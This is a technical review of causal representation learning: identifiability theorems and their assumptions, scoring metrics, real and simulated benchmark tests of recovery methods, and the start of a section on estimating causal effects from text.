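Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, point out that these videos don't fit the usual causal categories. They aren't ordinary interventional data, because nobody draws fresh noise for the whole system, and they aren't before-and-after pairs, because the untouched variables keep changing.

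Several views of one scene can help even if nobody intervenes. Suppose one camera sees both lamps and another sees lamp A and a window. A program can look for the most detailed description that is always the same whichever camera's images it uses. That description depends on lamp A alone, because the second camera can't see lamp B and the first can't see the window. If the cameras share several variables, the program recovers them as a block but may not separate them from each other.

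| Work | Data | Main assumptions | What the analyst recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squires and colleagues | One hard intervention per variable | Linear mixing, linear latent model | Variables and graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | One intervention per variable that fixes its value | Polynomial mixing | Variables and graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | One random hard intervention per variable | General mixing, linear latent model with bell-shaped noise | Variables and graph |
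| Varıcı and colleagues | One soft intervention per variable | Linear mixing | Order of ancestors, or the whole graph if effects are nonlinear enough |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two hard interventions per variable, with known pairing | General mixing, general latent model | Variables and graph |
| *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* | Images before and after random hard interventions | Same noise before and after, general mixing | Variables and graph |
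| CITRIS | Videos with labelled interventions | No effects within a frame | Variables |
| BISCUIT | Videos with a record of an agent's actions | Each interaction either happens or doesn't | Variables |
| Several views | Simultaneous recordings | Views share exact values of some variables | Shared variables, as a block |

### What the theorems take for granted

Most of these theorems concern unlimited data, and they share assumptions that a laboratory may find hard to meet.

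- Each intervention acts on a single latent variable. Squires and colleagues give the example of exposing cells to small molecules, where each molecule would have to modify only one mechanism in the cell. They don't expect all molecules to be so selective, and suggest keeping the ones that are.
- The interventions are hard. Ng and colleagues note that common techniques in genetics are soft. RNA interference, for instance, changes how a gene behaves without cutting it off from everything that regulates it.
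- The mixing function is injective, which means that different states of the world never produce the same image. A lamp behind a cupboard violates this, and so does one so bright that the sensor saturates.
- The mixing is free of noise and the same in every environment. Theorists can often remove independent camera noise mathematically first, but that generally requires knowing its distribution. If someone knocks the tripod between two environments, every pixel changes for a reason that has nothing to do with the lamps.
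- The analyst knows how many latent variables there are. Some theorems don't need this, since with linear, noiseless mixing she can count the independent directions in which the images vary. In their own experiments, however, Buchholz and colleagues supplied the number.

Most of the results also require that the latent graph has no loops and that the noise terms are independent of each other. A dimmer that controls both lamps but never appears in the image would violate the second condition.

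Part of the answer can sometimes be recovered even when an assumption fails. Soft interventions, for example, still reveal the order of the ancestors. But the theorems rarely show how wrong the answer becomes when an assumption is slightly false, as all of them are in practice. A theorem also doesn't guarantee that a program will find the answer. Buchholz and colleagues report that their method often fails to find the best solution when interventions change a variable's spread but not its mean, even though the variables are still identifiable in that case.

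### Invariance and what it adds

Yao and colleagues argue that most of these methods work the same way, and they show that 30 earlier results are special cases of one theorem. The theorem requires the representation to keep enough information about the images, and some part of it to stay the same wherever the analyst knows that something in the world stayed the same. Two views share the exact value of a variable. A normal environment and one with an intervention can share the distribution of the variables that the intervention did not affect. In a video, the way an untouched variable depends on the previous frame stays the same.

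Recovering variables does not have to involve causes. The analyst could recover lamp A's brightness from the two cameras without anyone acting on the lamp. In a test with artificial data, Yao and colleagues also found that methods designed for interventions need only a distribution that stays the same, even if no valid intervention produced it. The analyst does need causal assumptions to recover the causal graph. If a third camera sees lamp B but not lamp A, she can recover both brightnesses, but the two are correlated and she cannot tell which affects the other.

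The theorem makes a demanding assumption that nothing outside the chosen part is invariant in the same way. The lamp example easily violates it. If an experimenter disconnects the sensor and gives lamp B independent noise of variance 2, the distribution of Z1 stays the same, but so does the distribution of Z1 + 1.6 Z2, whose variance is 6.12 both before and after. A program that looks for a quantity with an unchanged distribution could return either. If a second experiment uses noise of variance 3, the variance of Z1 + 1.6 Z2 rises to 8.68, and only Z1 keeps its distribution. This helps explain why results with few assumptions about the latent model may require two interventions on each variable. Squires and colleagues need only one because they use the linear structure and all the environments together.

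An invariance can also identify a quantity other than the intended variables. When only lamp A changes, the only weighted sum of the brightnesses whose distribution stays the same is Z2 − 0.8 Z1, which is the sensor's jitter rather than either lamp.

Yao and colleagues prove that variables that belong to no invariant part are generally not identifiable, unless they are independent of the invariant ones and the representation keeps all the information in the image. They conclude that a program may learn to predict the effects of new settings of a lamp that someone adjusts in its training data, but generally can't learn to do this for a lamp that nobody adjusts.

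Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, give a sharper warning about a different kind of invariance. They caution against treating a representation's coordinates as the causes of an outcome just because the representation predicts that outcome reliably in every environment. One reason to look for such a representation is that a prediction from an outcome's direct causes keeps working when someone intervenes on those causes, as economists have known since the 1940s.

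Bing and colleagues consider this idea under ideal conditions, where the analyst has unlimited data and experimenters have set the latent causes to every possible combination of values. The best predictor that works in every environment is then unique. It maps the image to a representation and then the representation to a prediction, but these two stages are not individually unique, because the first can scramble the representation in any reversible way if the second undoes the scrambling.

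In the lamp example, suppose a meter shows Z1 + Z2 plus noise. Adding the two brightnesses predicts the reading in every environment, and so does multiplying W1 by √2. Requiring the second stage to be linear doesn't help much, because a single outcome constrains only one direction of the representation. If the meter responded to lamp A alone, the program could replace Z2 with its cube without making its predictions any worse.

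This is consistent with the theorem of Yao and colleagues, which assumes that the analyst knows which data share which invariance and that nothing else shares it. A single outcome provides far less information. Bing and colleagues stress that their result is not a problem for someone who only wants reliable predictions.

### Fewer environments, and messier ones

One intervention per variable is hard to achieve in a cell with thousands of genes. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) reduce the number of interventions needed by letting each one act on many variables at once. With linear mixing, the number of environments needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

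Their interventions hold variables constant. For any two variables, some environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse. With four environments, an experimenter can meet this condition for six variables by holding each one constant in a different pair of environments. With 13 environments, she could cover 1,716 variables by holding each one constant in a different set of six. She doesn't have to know which variables she is holding constant, as long as they happen to meet the condition.

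The method works because a constant variable adds no variation to the images. If lamp A is constant, the images vary only along lamp B's pattern of light, P_B, and if lamp B is constant, they vary only along P_A. With more variables, the analyst collects the environments in which a given variable can vary and finds the one direction of variation they all share. In the same room, independent component analysis could recover only P_A + 0.8 P_B and P_B.

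Recovering the graph also requires a second version of the ordinary environment in which the noise terms have different variances, and the ratio of new variance to old must differ for each variable. The analyst then looks for combinations of the recovered variables that are uncorrelated in both versions. If A drives B, these combinations are Z1 and Z2 − 0.8 Z1, which shows that B's equation contains A.

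Lee and colleagues also show how much data this takes. With n samples, p measurements and at most r variables free to vary in any of the interventions, the typical error in a variable's pattern shrinks at least as fast as √(r log(pn)/n), apart from constants. Halving the error therefore takes roughly four times as much data. It would take sixteen times as much under the only earlier bound they know of, which is for single-variable interventions and shrinks with the fourth root of n. The method finds the correct graph with high probability if the weakest arrow is stronger than a multiple of √(d² log(pn)/n), where d is the number of latent variables.

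These guarantees depend heavily on the setting. The theorem doesn't cover real camera noise, which varies in every direction and would obscure the patterns the method looks for. An object that moves across the frame breaks the linearity assumption. Combined gene edits, which Lee and colleagues have in mind, fit the design better than photographs do, provided the edits really switch the genes off.

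Ng and colleagues instead require more environments but place fewer restrictions on the interventions, which may be soft, act on several variables and have unknown targets. The mixing function can be any smooth, reversible function. The latent variables must have nonlinear effects with additive Gaussian noise.

Their proof works backwards through the causal order, starting with variables that affect nothing else. The log of the joint density depends on such a variable only through a squared term with a constant weight, so certain third derivatives are zero. The analyst uses this to identify one such variable, finds its causes, sets it aside and repeats the search among the rest. Earlier work by Kun Zhang's group used second derivatives, which can show that two variables are neighbours but generally can't give the direction of every arrow.

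The theorem requires at least 8 environments for two variables with one arrow, and 14 for a chain of three. The mechanisms must also change in sufficiently different ways across the environments. At least some of the effects must be nonlinear in some environment, so the theorem doesn't apply to the lamps.

Even with a nonlinear sensor, the theorem would guarantee recovery of the full graph but not full recovery of lamp B. Each recovered variable may be mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly affect everything the variable affects. Lamp B affects nothing, so lamp A meets this condition trivially, and the program could return Z2 + cZ1 in place of Z2. Soft interventions leave this ambiguity, which a hard intervention removed. It doesn't matter for learning whether A affects B, but it does for learning how much brighter B gets.

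### Intervening on variables without names

The research aims to find variables that nobody has named, yet the theorems require an intervention on each of them. This is somewhat circular, because an experimenter who could carry out those interventions would seem to know the variables already.

The usual reply is that an experimenter can intervene without knowing which variable the intervention targets. A biologist can add a chemical to cells and record which cells received it, without knowing what it does inside them. In the theorems of Squires et al. and Buchholz et al., the analyst needs to know only which data came from which environment, and can infer the targets from the data. With linear mixing, she can also work out which environment had no intervention and which environments share a target.

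This answers the part of the objection about labels, though less completely for some theorems than for others. Ng and colleagues prove that, for single-variable interventions, knowing which environments share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the names of the variables. The result of von Kügelgen and colleagues requires knowing which environments share a target, so it assumes more than it may seem to.

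A harder version of the objection is that the assumption of one variable per intervention is about the very variables the analyst is trying to find. Suppose the room has a control panel with one slider for overall brightness and another for the balance between the lamps. Moving the first slider at random changes W1 and leaves W2 alone. An analyst who assumes single-variable interventions will then recover the sum and the difference, and her model will correctly predict what the sliders do. Another analyst, who applies the theorem just as correctly to data from someone turning the lamps' own knobs, will recover Z1 and Z2.

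If causal variables are whatever someone can intervene on, this is as it should be. But whoever chose the interventions has then also chosen the variables. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly argued that somebody must decide which actions count as interventions on what. Data can expose some bad choices. Under linear mixing, when an intervention acts on a single variable, the change in the precision matrix has rank at most 2, and Squires and colleagues provide a statistical test based on their assumptions. An intervention that acted on three unrelated mechanisms would usually fail it. With only two latent variables, the rank can never exceed 2, so both the sliders and the knobs would pass a check of the rank alone.

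## How recovery methods perform on real and realistic data: tests since 2024

The theorems describe what can be recovered from unlimited data. To test what a program recovers from a finite set of images, researchers need a system whose variables they already know. They hide the variables from the program, give it the images and whatever extra information its theorem requires, and compare its output with the true variables. In recent tests with a real camera and with more realistic simulations, programs have done much worse than the theorems might suggest.

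### Scoring a recovered variable

Most studies report one or more of three scores:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each true variable with a different learned coordinate, choosing the matches that give the highest average correlation. Signs don't count, and 1 is a perfect score.
- R² is the share of a true variable's variance that a second program can predict from the learned coordinates.
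- The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one.

All three can mislead when the variables affect each other. Suppose a program analyzes the room with the two lamps and returns 2Z1 + Z2 and Z1 + 2Z2. Neither coordinate follows a single lamp, but the MCC is 0.98. The same mixtures would score 0.89 if the lamps varied independently, so the correlation between the lamps raises the score without improving the answer. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score of a typical linear mixture approaches 1 as the correlation between the true variables approaches 1.

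They also found that a program can get a high MCC by chance or by leaving variables out. A representation made of random numbers scored 0.83 when it had half as many coordinates as there were samples, because with that many coordinates, some match by chance. If the score averages only the matched pairs, a program that recovers one variable out of ten and drops the rest gets a perfect 1.

R² measures how much information the representation keeps, whether or not it separates the variables. The two mixtures above have an R² of 1 for both lamps, because you can solve them for Z1 and Z2. Computing R² for one coordinate at a time doesn't fix this. A coordinate that exactly equals lamp A's brightness has an R² of 0.64 for lamp B, only because A drives B.

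Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, use three related variables to demonstrate the problem. They trained a program to recover only the first, which it did with an R² of 0.998. Its R² for the other two was 0.75 and 0.80. They then deliberately spoiled the representation by mixing in those two variables. Their R² scores fell to 0.54 and 0.66, although mixing them in might be expected to raise the scores.

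Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether a coordinate still carries information about a variable once all the other true variables are known. Once we know lamp A's brightness, a coordinate that records only that brightness adds no information about lamp B, but the coordinate Z1 + Z2 does. T-MEX counts how often such tests disagree with what a theorem guarantees. It averaged 0.12 for the good representation and 2 for the spoiled one. The score depends on the statistical test used and, like the other scores, requires the true values of the variables.

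A program can also get a perfect SHD when one of its variables is wrong. If it returns Z1 and Z1 + Z2 and draws an arrow from the first to the second, its graph has no errors, but its second variable is not lamp B. Yao, Huang and colleagues therefore advise against reporting a graph score without also checking the variables.

### Tests that suit the method

Until recently, most researchers tested a new method on data they had generated to satisfy its assumptions. Such a test can reveal a mistake in the proof or the code, but not whether the assumptions hold in other data.

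Generated data can also contain clues that real data would lack. Suppose a simulation produces a chain of variables in which each equals the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting the variables by variance gives their causal order. Reisach and colleagues found in 2021 that this sorting recovers the order in some widely used kinds of synthetic data, as Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*.

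Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery from major machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. These papers mostly concern data with named variables, and 62% used at least some real data. Of the real datasets, 80% had 20 variables or fewer, and over a third of the papers with real data relied on the same dataset about proteins in immune cells. Fewer than one paper in ten checked whether the learned model could predict the effects of an intervention.

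They found the situation worse for methods that start from images, which had been compared almost exclusively on simple synthetic pictures. One common set shows a single 3D object under varying conditions and has seven latent variables. Others show a robot arm that can touch lights (four variables), a pinball game (five), and a version of the video game Pong (six). The variables are simple properties such as position and colour. Most of the pictures have plain textures and few objects, and no object hides another.

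### A tunnel with five inputs

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a physical device simple enough that, in their view, any general method ought to work on it. The device is a closed tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarizing filters between them. Sensors along the tunnel measure the light. A computer sets the five variables that the methods should recover: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles θ1 and θ2 of the filters.

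The optics are well understood. Pixel values rise almost in proportion to the LED settings until the centre of the picture is overexposed. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ1 − θ2) + β, where θ1 and θ2 are the filters' angles and β is a small constant for light that leaks through when the filters are at right angles. That factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames form a halo at the edge of the picture that reveals each angle separately.

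To check that the images contain enough information to recover the true inputs, the team trained a small neural network on 5,000 images labelled with those inputs. On new images, it predicted the inputs with an R² of 0.976 for one of the two datasets and 0.914 for the other. A lack of information in the images therefore could not explain a failure by a method that works without labels.

The team also built a simulation of the tunnel as a control. A small neural network, trained on separate images from the tunnel, generated a picture for any setting of the inputs, and formulas based on physics generated the sensor readings. The simulated pictures look much like the real ones but have no noise. In the real tunnel, the LEDs flicker about 2,000 times a second and the camera adds errors, and the filter angles change the relative strength of these two sources of noise. This noise isn't simply added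 to each pixel's value, so the usual mathematical method for handling camera noise doesn't apply.

The team tested each method on inputs that fit its assumptions, so only the step from inputs to images could violate those assumptions. The first was the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which learns by telling environments apart. For this test, the team drew the five inputs from a linear causal model with bell-shaped noise and shifted the mean of one input at a time, which gave six environments of 10,000 images each.

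The second was CITRIS, the method for videos with labelled interventions. The team programmed the inputs to change over a sequence of 100,000 frames. Green followed red, blue followed green, and the second filter turned towards the first when blue was stronger than red and away from it otherwise. At most steps, the computer also set one input at random and recorded which one.

| Method and score | Perfect score | Real images | Simulated images |
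| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive, MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, SHD | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average R² for the matching input | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for a non-matching input | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulated images and badly on the real ones. A correlation of 0.285 means that a learned coordinate explains about 8% of its input's variance. The team gave the method the true number of arrows and counted a reversed arrow as two errors, so every missed arrow adds two to the SHD. The method therefore got one arrow wrong in the simulation and nearly four on average with the real images. Five runs on the real images from different random starting points also produced very different graphs.

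CITRIS failed on both kinds of image. It assigns each learned coordinate to one of the inputs, but the coordinates assigned to an input contained almost no information about it. Some contained a good deal of information about a different input. Correlation between the inputs can't explain this, because the team tested the coordinates on extra data in which the inputs varied independently.

The third method, by Dingling Yao and colleagues, looks for what several views of the same moment share. It received the pictures along with three sets of sensor readings. The first set measured light and electrical current, which depended on the three LED settings. The other two each measured the angle of one filter. The method recovered the LED settings from the pictures and the first set of readings. This success is odd because different LED settings can produce similar readings, which the theory doesn't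 allow.

The other two pairings should have been easier, because each angle sensor reports its angle almost exactly and the program only had to find the same angle in the pictures. The program learned to copy the sensor's reading, but the part that processes pictures did not learn to detect the angle. As in the successful pairing, the scores for real and simulated data were similar.

### Why the methods failed in the tunnel

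Gamella and colleagues distinguish two causes of failure. The method's assumptions may not hold for the data, so that even the best solution to the training problem does not recover the true variables. Or the best solution may recover them, but the program may not find it because training gets stuck, the network has an unsuitable design or there are too few images.

In the control test, the contrastive method's code worked on simulated pictures without noise, with inputs drawn in the same way. This suggests that the method failed on the real pictures because its assumptions were wrong. The team suggests that the method needs to detect interventions in the latent variables and that noise makes this hard. This is plausible, but the simulator may also have missed some other detail of the real pictures. Adding realistic noise to the simulated pictures would test the explanation more directly.

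The control is less informative about the other two methods, because they also failed without the noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that a combination of both causes is likely. For the multi-view method, one of their checks supports the stronger conclusion that a better solution existed and training without labels didn't find it. The network that had failed to find the angles in the pictures reached an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels, and the networks for the angle sensors reached 0.998. Two networks this accurate would agree almost perfectly, and the method rewards agreement between views.

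No such check exists for CITRIS, which has many interacting parts. The team tried training for longer, using fewer coordinates and fixing the assignment of coordinates to inputs, but none of these helped. They left out one step of the original procedure, which uses the true values of the variables to choose between trained models, because nobody would have those values in practice. Scores they computed during training gave no sign that leaving it out made the final result worse.

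As further precautions, they reproduced experiments from the original papers, consulted the developers of two of the methods and searched widely over training settings. Even so, small choices affected the results. The contrastive method failed whenever the noise terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean, which seems a trivial change.

The team cautions that a method that fails in such a simple setting will probably fail in harder ones, but a method that passes might still fail elsewhere. The test covers only the step from variables to pictures. Red affects green in the tunnel only because a computer makes it do so, so the experiment can't show whether causal relations in nature have the form the theorems require. The team could include only methods whose code was public or whose authors would share it.

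They later corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multi-view method, and his colleagues. They mainly clarified that different inputs do produce different pictures, and they removed an incorrect statement about R². They also no longer expect a score near zero for inputs that two views don't share, since these inputs may be correlated with the shared ones. The two failed pairings still count as failures, because an input that both views share should have a score near 1 however the inputs are related.

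### CausalVerse

A single device can't represent the variety of real scenes. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, made with the kind of software used for films and video games. Its 24 scenes include people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos in total. The number of variables ranges from 3 to more than 100. Researchers can change the causal model behind a scene and generate new data, for example to satisfy a particular theorem's assumptions.

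The first comparison used three kinds of still image: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and light bending as it passes through a material. Chen and colleagues deliberately did not adjust the data to suit the methods. The averages were:

| Method | MCC | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with the true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change, which compares environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
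| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multi-view | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity, which favours graphs with few arrows | 0.26 | 0.32 |

For three of the four methods without labels, R² is far higher than the MCC, which means the learned coordinates contain most of the information about the variables but mix them together. This is expected for the contrastive and multi-view methods, which are designed to recover groups of variables, not to separate the variables within a group. (This contrastive method is different from the one in the tunnel.) Sufficient Change is designed to separate individual variables, but its theory requires more than the four environments used here.

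*CausalVerse* also shows how much that requirement matters. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved. In another experiment, they gave the method pictures of people in rooms, each with the wrong environment label. Its R² dropped to −6.8, far worse than guessing the average every time. A program trained with the true values still did reasonably well on the same pictures.

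Videos were harder. Five methods designed for sequences had MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25 on a scene with falling objects and a scene with a robot. Their R² was between 0.49 and 0.65, so they also lost much of the information. R² was lower for the falling objects than for the robot, perhaps because the objects were small in the picture.

Camera noise probably caused the contrastive method's failure in the tunnel, and *CausalVerse* has none. Its causal models are also all hand-designed. The methods' scores on it are already low, but they could still overstate how well the methods would work on real videos.

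*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) reports a similar gap between keeping information and separating it into variables. In four simulated control tasks, it compares three programs that learn to predict how a scene will respond to an agent's actions. All three kept most of the information about the scene's state, but they may still have mixed the variables.

### Settling for blocks of variables

If programs tend to keep information without separating it, it may be worth considering the more modest goal of recovering variables as a group. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026), study when a program can do this. Their "active block" is the set of all variables that at least one intervention acts on. They aim to learn as many coordinates as the block has variables, so that the coordinates together determine the block and depend on nothing outside it.

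Suppose the room with the two lamps also has a window, and that the daylight and the lamps don't affect each other. An experimenter can use only the control panel's two sliders, one for overall brightness and one for balance, so every intervention changes both lamps. By the theorem, two learned coordinates can capture the state of the lamps without any trace of the daylight, but neither coordinate is guaranteed to match a single lamp. The choice between the sliders and the lamps' own knobs no longer matters, because both recover the same block.

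The theorem has two main conditions. First, every direct cause of a variable in the block must also be in the block. If the experimenter changed only lamp B, this condition would fail, because lamp A affects B through the sensor. Second, the interventions must together change the distribution in as many independent directions as the block has variables. If both conditions are met, the interventions can be soft, act on several variables at once and have unknown targets.

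The proof uses the gradient of the log density in each environment, which an intervention changes only in the directions of its targets and their direct causes. The first condition keeps all these directions inside the block. A program can therefore look for a representation that reproduces the images and confines the changes to as many coordinates as the block has variables. The second condition guarantees that these coordinates contain nothing from outside the block. The theorem still requires independent samples, a known number of latent variables and images that determine the state of the scene.

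Acartürk and colleagues tested two versions of the method on two-camera images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. The first version is meant to recover each joint angle separately, and it was tested on data that meet all the usual assumptions, including two hard interventions on every joint. Its typical error ranged from about 7 degrees for the best joint to about 27 degrees for the worst.

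For comparison, the researchers trained RoboPEPP, an existing program that learns from pictures with known joint angles. With about 6,500 labelled poses, or 5% of the dataset, RoboPEPP was more accurate than their method, which learns without labels, on four of the six joints and slightly less accurate on the other two. With all the labels, its typical error was between about 2 and 6 degrees. The researchers call the 5% result comparable to their own. This is roughly fair, but they also used 1,000 poses with known angles to put their method's learned coordinates on the right scale before scoring. With a similar number of labels, about 1,300, RoboPEPP was less accurate than their method on every joint.

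The second version tries to recover the six joint angles as a block, using videos that break several of the theorem's assumptions. A controller moved the arm from one pose to another, so neighbouring frames were nearly the same. In each environment, mainly one joint moved, but the others shifted slightly too. The program had up to 32 coordinates, six of which were meant to hold the block. With 32 coordinates, those six predicted the joint angles with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.23 when the program learned only to reproduce the pictures.

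This shows that the method gathers information about the joints in the intended place. But it is a weak test of the theorem, because the interventions reached all six joints. The active block therefore contained every variable, and the lamp-and-window problem did not arise. The extra training term also lowered the R² for all 32 coordinates together from 0.77 to 0.67. The video results come from a single random seed, and all the experiments were simulated. In the experiments with separate joints, recovery failed for a joint that stayed hidden from the camera, and only a second camera solved the problem.

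### Graphs from pixels, with the variables supplied

Ding and colleagues avoid the recovery problem by specifying the variables in advance and training their program on pictures labelled with the variables' values. The program must then find the graph and predict the effects of interventions. Even with this help, its results vary a lot. Its graphs had no errors in a simulation of four dominoes that knock each other over, or in a task where a robot picks up objects and puts them down. The structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts errors in a graph's edges, was 4 for another domino scene with seven variables, 7 for a set of gears and 9 for a spring. An older method had fewer errors for the gears and for a balance.

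A smaller experiment isolated the effect of interventions. After the same initial training, the program received either 1,800 or 3,600 extra records to help it find the graph. It found the correct graph when these records came from interventions, but six lines still had no direction when they came from passive observation, which fits the theory.

The study's main idea is to use interventions to correct the program's readings. Suppose the program reads 0.7 from the picture when someone sets lamp B to 1, and 1.2 when they set it to 2. With enough such pairs, an analyst can fit a curve that converts readings into true settings. Ding and colleagues fit a reversible curve for each variable, so that the program can also turn a predicted setting back into a picture. They then keep the curves fixed while the program learns the graph.

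In the domino scene with seven variables, this correction reduced the average error of the readings by about 40%. It also reduced the average error of the predicted effects, but only in two of the three runs. A straight line did about as well as a curve, with slightly smaller errors for settings in the usual range and slightly larger errors for more extreme ones.

When the researchers retrained the part of the program that reads the pictures, its readings became more accurate than those from the fitted curves, but its errors in predicting effects were twice as large in the usual range and three times as large beyond it. They warn that the retraining also changed the part that draws pictures, so the comparison doesn't identify the reason. Still, the result suggests that testing only how well a program reads its variables is not enough. Brouillard and colleagues similarly recommend testing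 whether programs can predict the effects of interventions.

### Bad theory or unfinished engineering

One reading of these results is that the theorems assume conditions too unlike those in the real world. The contrastive method was much less accurate on real pictures than on clean ones, Sufficient Change did poorly without enough environments, and the robot method failed when a joint was hidden. Real cameras are noisy, objects often hide each other, and few laboratories can intervene on everything. If this reading is right, better code would bring limited gains, and researchers need theorems with weaker conditions, such as the one about blocks.

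Gamella and colleagues, by contrast, write that the theory is already quite advanced in many respects and is not the only bottleneck, and that the field has mostly responded to the lack of applications by proving more theorems. They want more work on robust programs that are easy to reproduce. Their own results support this for two of the three methods, which failed even on the clean simulation. Until such a method works there, we can learn little from its results on real images about whether its assumptions are realistic.

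There is therefore a strong case for fixing the engineering problems first. The assumptions could still cause problems once the programs work. The contrastive method came closest to its theoretically predicted performance in the simulation but failed on the real pictures.

The tests have so far examined only some of the assumptions. In the tunnel, *CausalVerse*, and the robot simulations, people decided how the variables would affect each other, so nobody has yet had to ask whether the true relations contain loops or hidden common causes, or whether intervening on one variable leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. All these questions would arise with a cell or a climate, but researchers usually don't know the true variables there, so they can't check a program's answers against them.

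## Estimating effects when the cause is inside a text or image: methods from 2018

Many researchers don't need to recover every variable behind their data. A political scientist may want to know whether mentioning military service makes voters like a candidate more, and she can already say what counts as a mention. What she can't list is everything else in a biography that might influence a voter. Since about 2018, statisticians and social scientists have developed methods for this situation, in which the researcher names one variable and leaves the rest in the raw data. The raw data can play different roles:

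- It can contain the treatment. Someone who asks whether a polite tone wins replies to emails is asking about one feature of a text that also has a topic, a length and a style.
- It can contain a confounder. A hospital's records list who received a drug and who recovered, but the severity of the illness, which influenced both, may appear only in the doctors' notes.
- It can contain the outcome. A biologist can expose ants to a chemical at random, but to find out whether they then groom each other more, a person or a program has to recognize grooming on video.

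### Turning texts into variables

In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call the rule that turns a text into a variable the codebook function, g. For a candidate's biography, g could be 1 if the candidate is a lawyer and 0 otherwise. A person could apply this rule by reading the biography, or a program could search for words such as "attorney". Every study that measures something in texts uses such a rule, even if nobody writes it down. Egami and colleagues think no single rule is correct for all purposes, as Chalupka does for images. But they ask that the label match what the rule measures, because researchers are tempted to give a narrow measure a broad name that makes the finding sound more important.

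Researchers rarely know g before they see the texts. They read some, notice themes and revise their categories, or have a program suggest categories. This causes problems if they then estimate an effect from the same texts.

Suppose an experimenter treats two of four people, chosen by lottery, and asks all four to write about politics. Persons 1 and 2 would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 would write about polarization if treated and about immigration if not. If the lottery picks persons 1 and 2, the answers cover two topics, morals and immigration. If it picks persons 1 and 3, they cover all four. A researcher who makes one category per topic will therefore measure different outcomes depending on the lottery. Bias is the gap between the true effect and the average estimate over all possible lotteries, so it is undefined here because the estimates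 are for different outcomes.

Trying several codebooks on the same data also produces false findings. If a treatment has no effect and a researcher tries 20 unrelated codebooks, the chance that at least one shows an effect at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The largest of the 20 estimates will on average be 1.9 standard errors above zero. Even an honest researcher can report such a false finding, because it is easy to think of a reason for a pattern after seeing it.

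In the published version of the paper, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) recommend splitting the texts at random, by default in half. The researcher can revise the codebook freely on one half, then fixes it and uses the other half once, to estimate the effect. The main drawback is lower precision, because using half the data makes the standard error about 41% larger. Another team with a different split might also settle on different categories, which Egami and colleagues accept as a normal part of research.

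Splitting the data does not remove confounding inside the texts. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) discusses an experiment by Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer, who collected 1,246 biographies of candidates from Wikipedia. Each of 1,886 voters rated up to four of them, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 100. The random choice lets researchers measure the effect of showing one whole biography rather than another. It doesn't isolate the effect of military service, because the biographies of veterans may also differ in education, family and length. Comparing average ratings for veterans and non-veterans gives the right answer only if the other features that affect ratings are unrelated to military service. Otherwise, the analyst has to adjust for those features without knowing what they are.

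### Why adjusting for the whole text fails

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain why adjusting for the whole text doesn't work, even though the text contains all the features. Adjustment compares treated and untreated cases that are otherwise alike, so it requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each treatment. The table shows what happens with 200 invented emails.

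| Emails compared | Polite emails answered | Rude emails answered | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All emails | 58 of 100 | 62 of 100 | −4 points |
| Simple questions | 18 of 20 | 56 of 80 | +20 points |
| Legal disputes | 40 of 80 | 6 of 20 | +20 points |
| Exact text: "Could you please send the form?" | 1 of 1 | None exist | Unknown |
| Exact text: "Send the form now." | None exist | 1 of 1 | Unknown |

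Politeness seems to hurt slightly in the full set, because people in this example write politely about legal disputes, and emails about those are slow to get answers. Within each topic, politeness helps by 20 points. But an analyst who compares only emails with identical wording has no polite and rude emails to compare. The wording determines the tone, so the probability that an email is polite, given its full text, is always 0 or 1. A larger dataset wouldn't help, because a polite email and a rude one never have exactly the same words.

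The analyst therefore needs a summary that keeps the topic and drops the tone. If she knew that topic was the only confounder, she could just record the topic. The methods below are designed to learn such a summary when nobody knows which features matter.

### Keeping only what matters for the comparison

Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, mainly consider texts that contain a confounder. They ask, for example, whether including a theorem improves a paper's chance of acceptance at a conference. Papers in technical fields contain more theorems, and acceptance rates may differ between fields. The data doesn't list each paper's field, but it includes the abstract.

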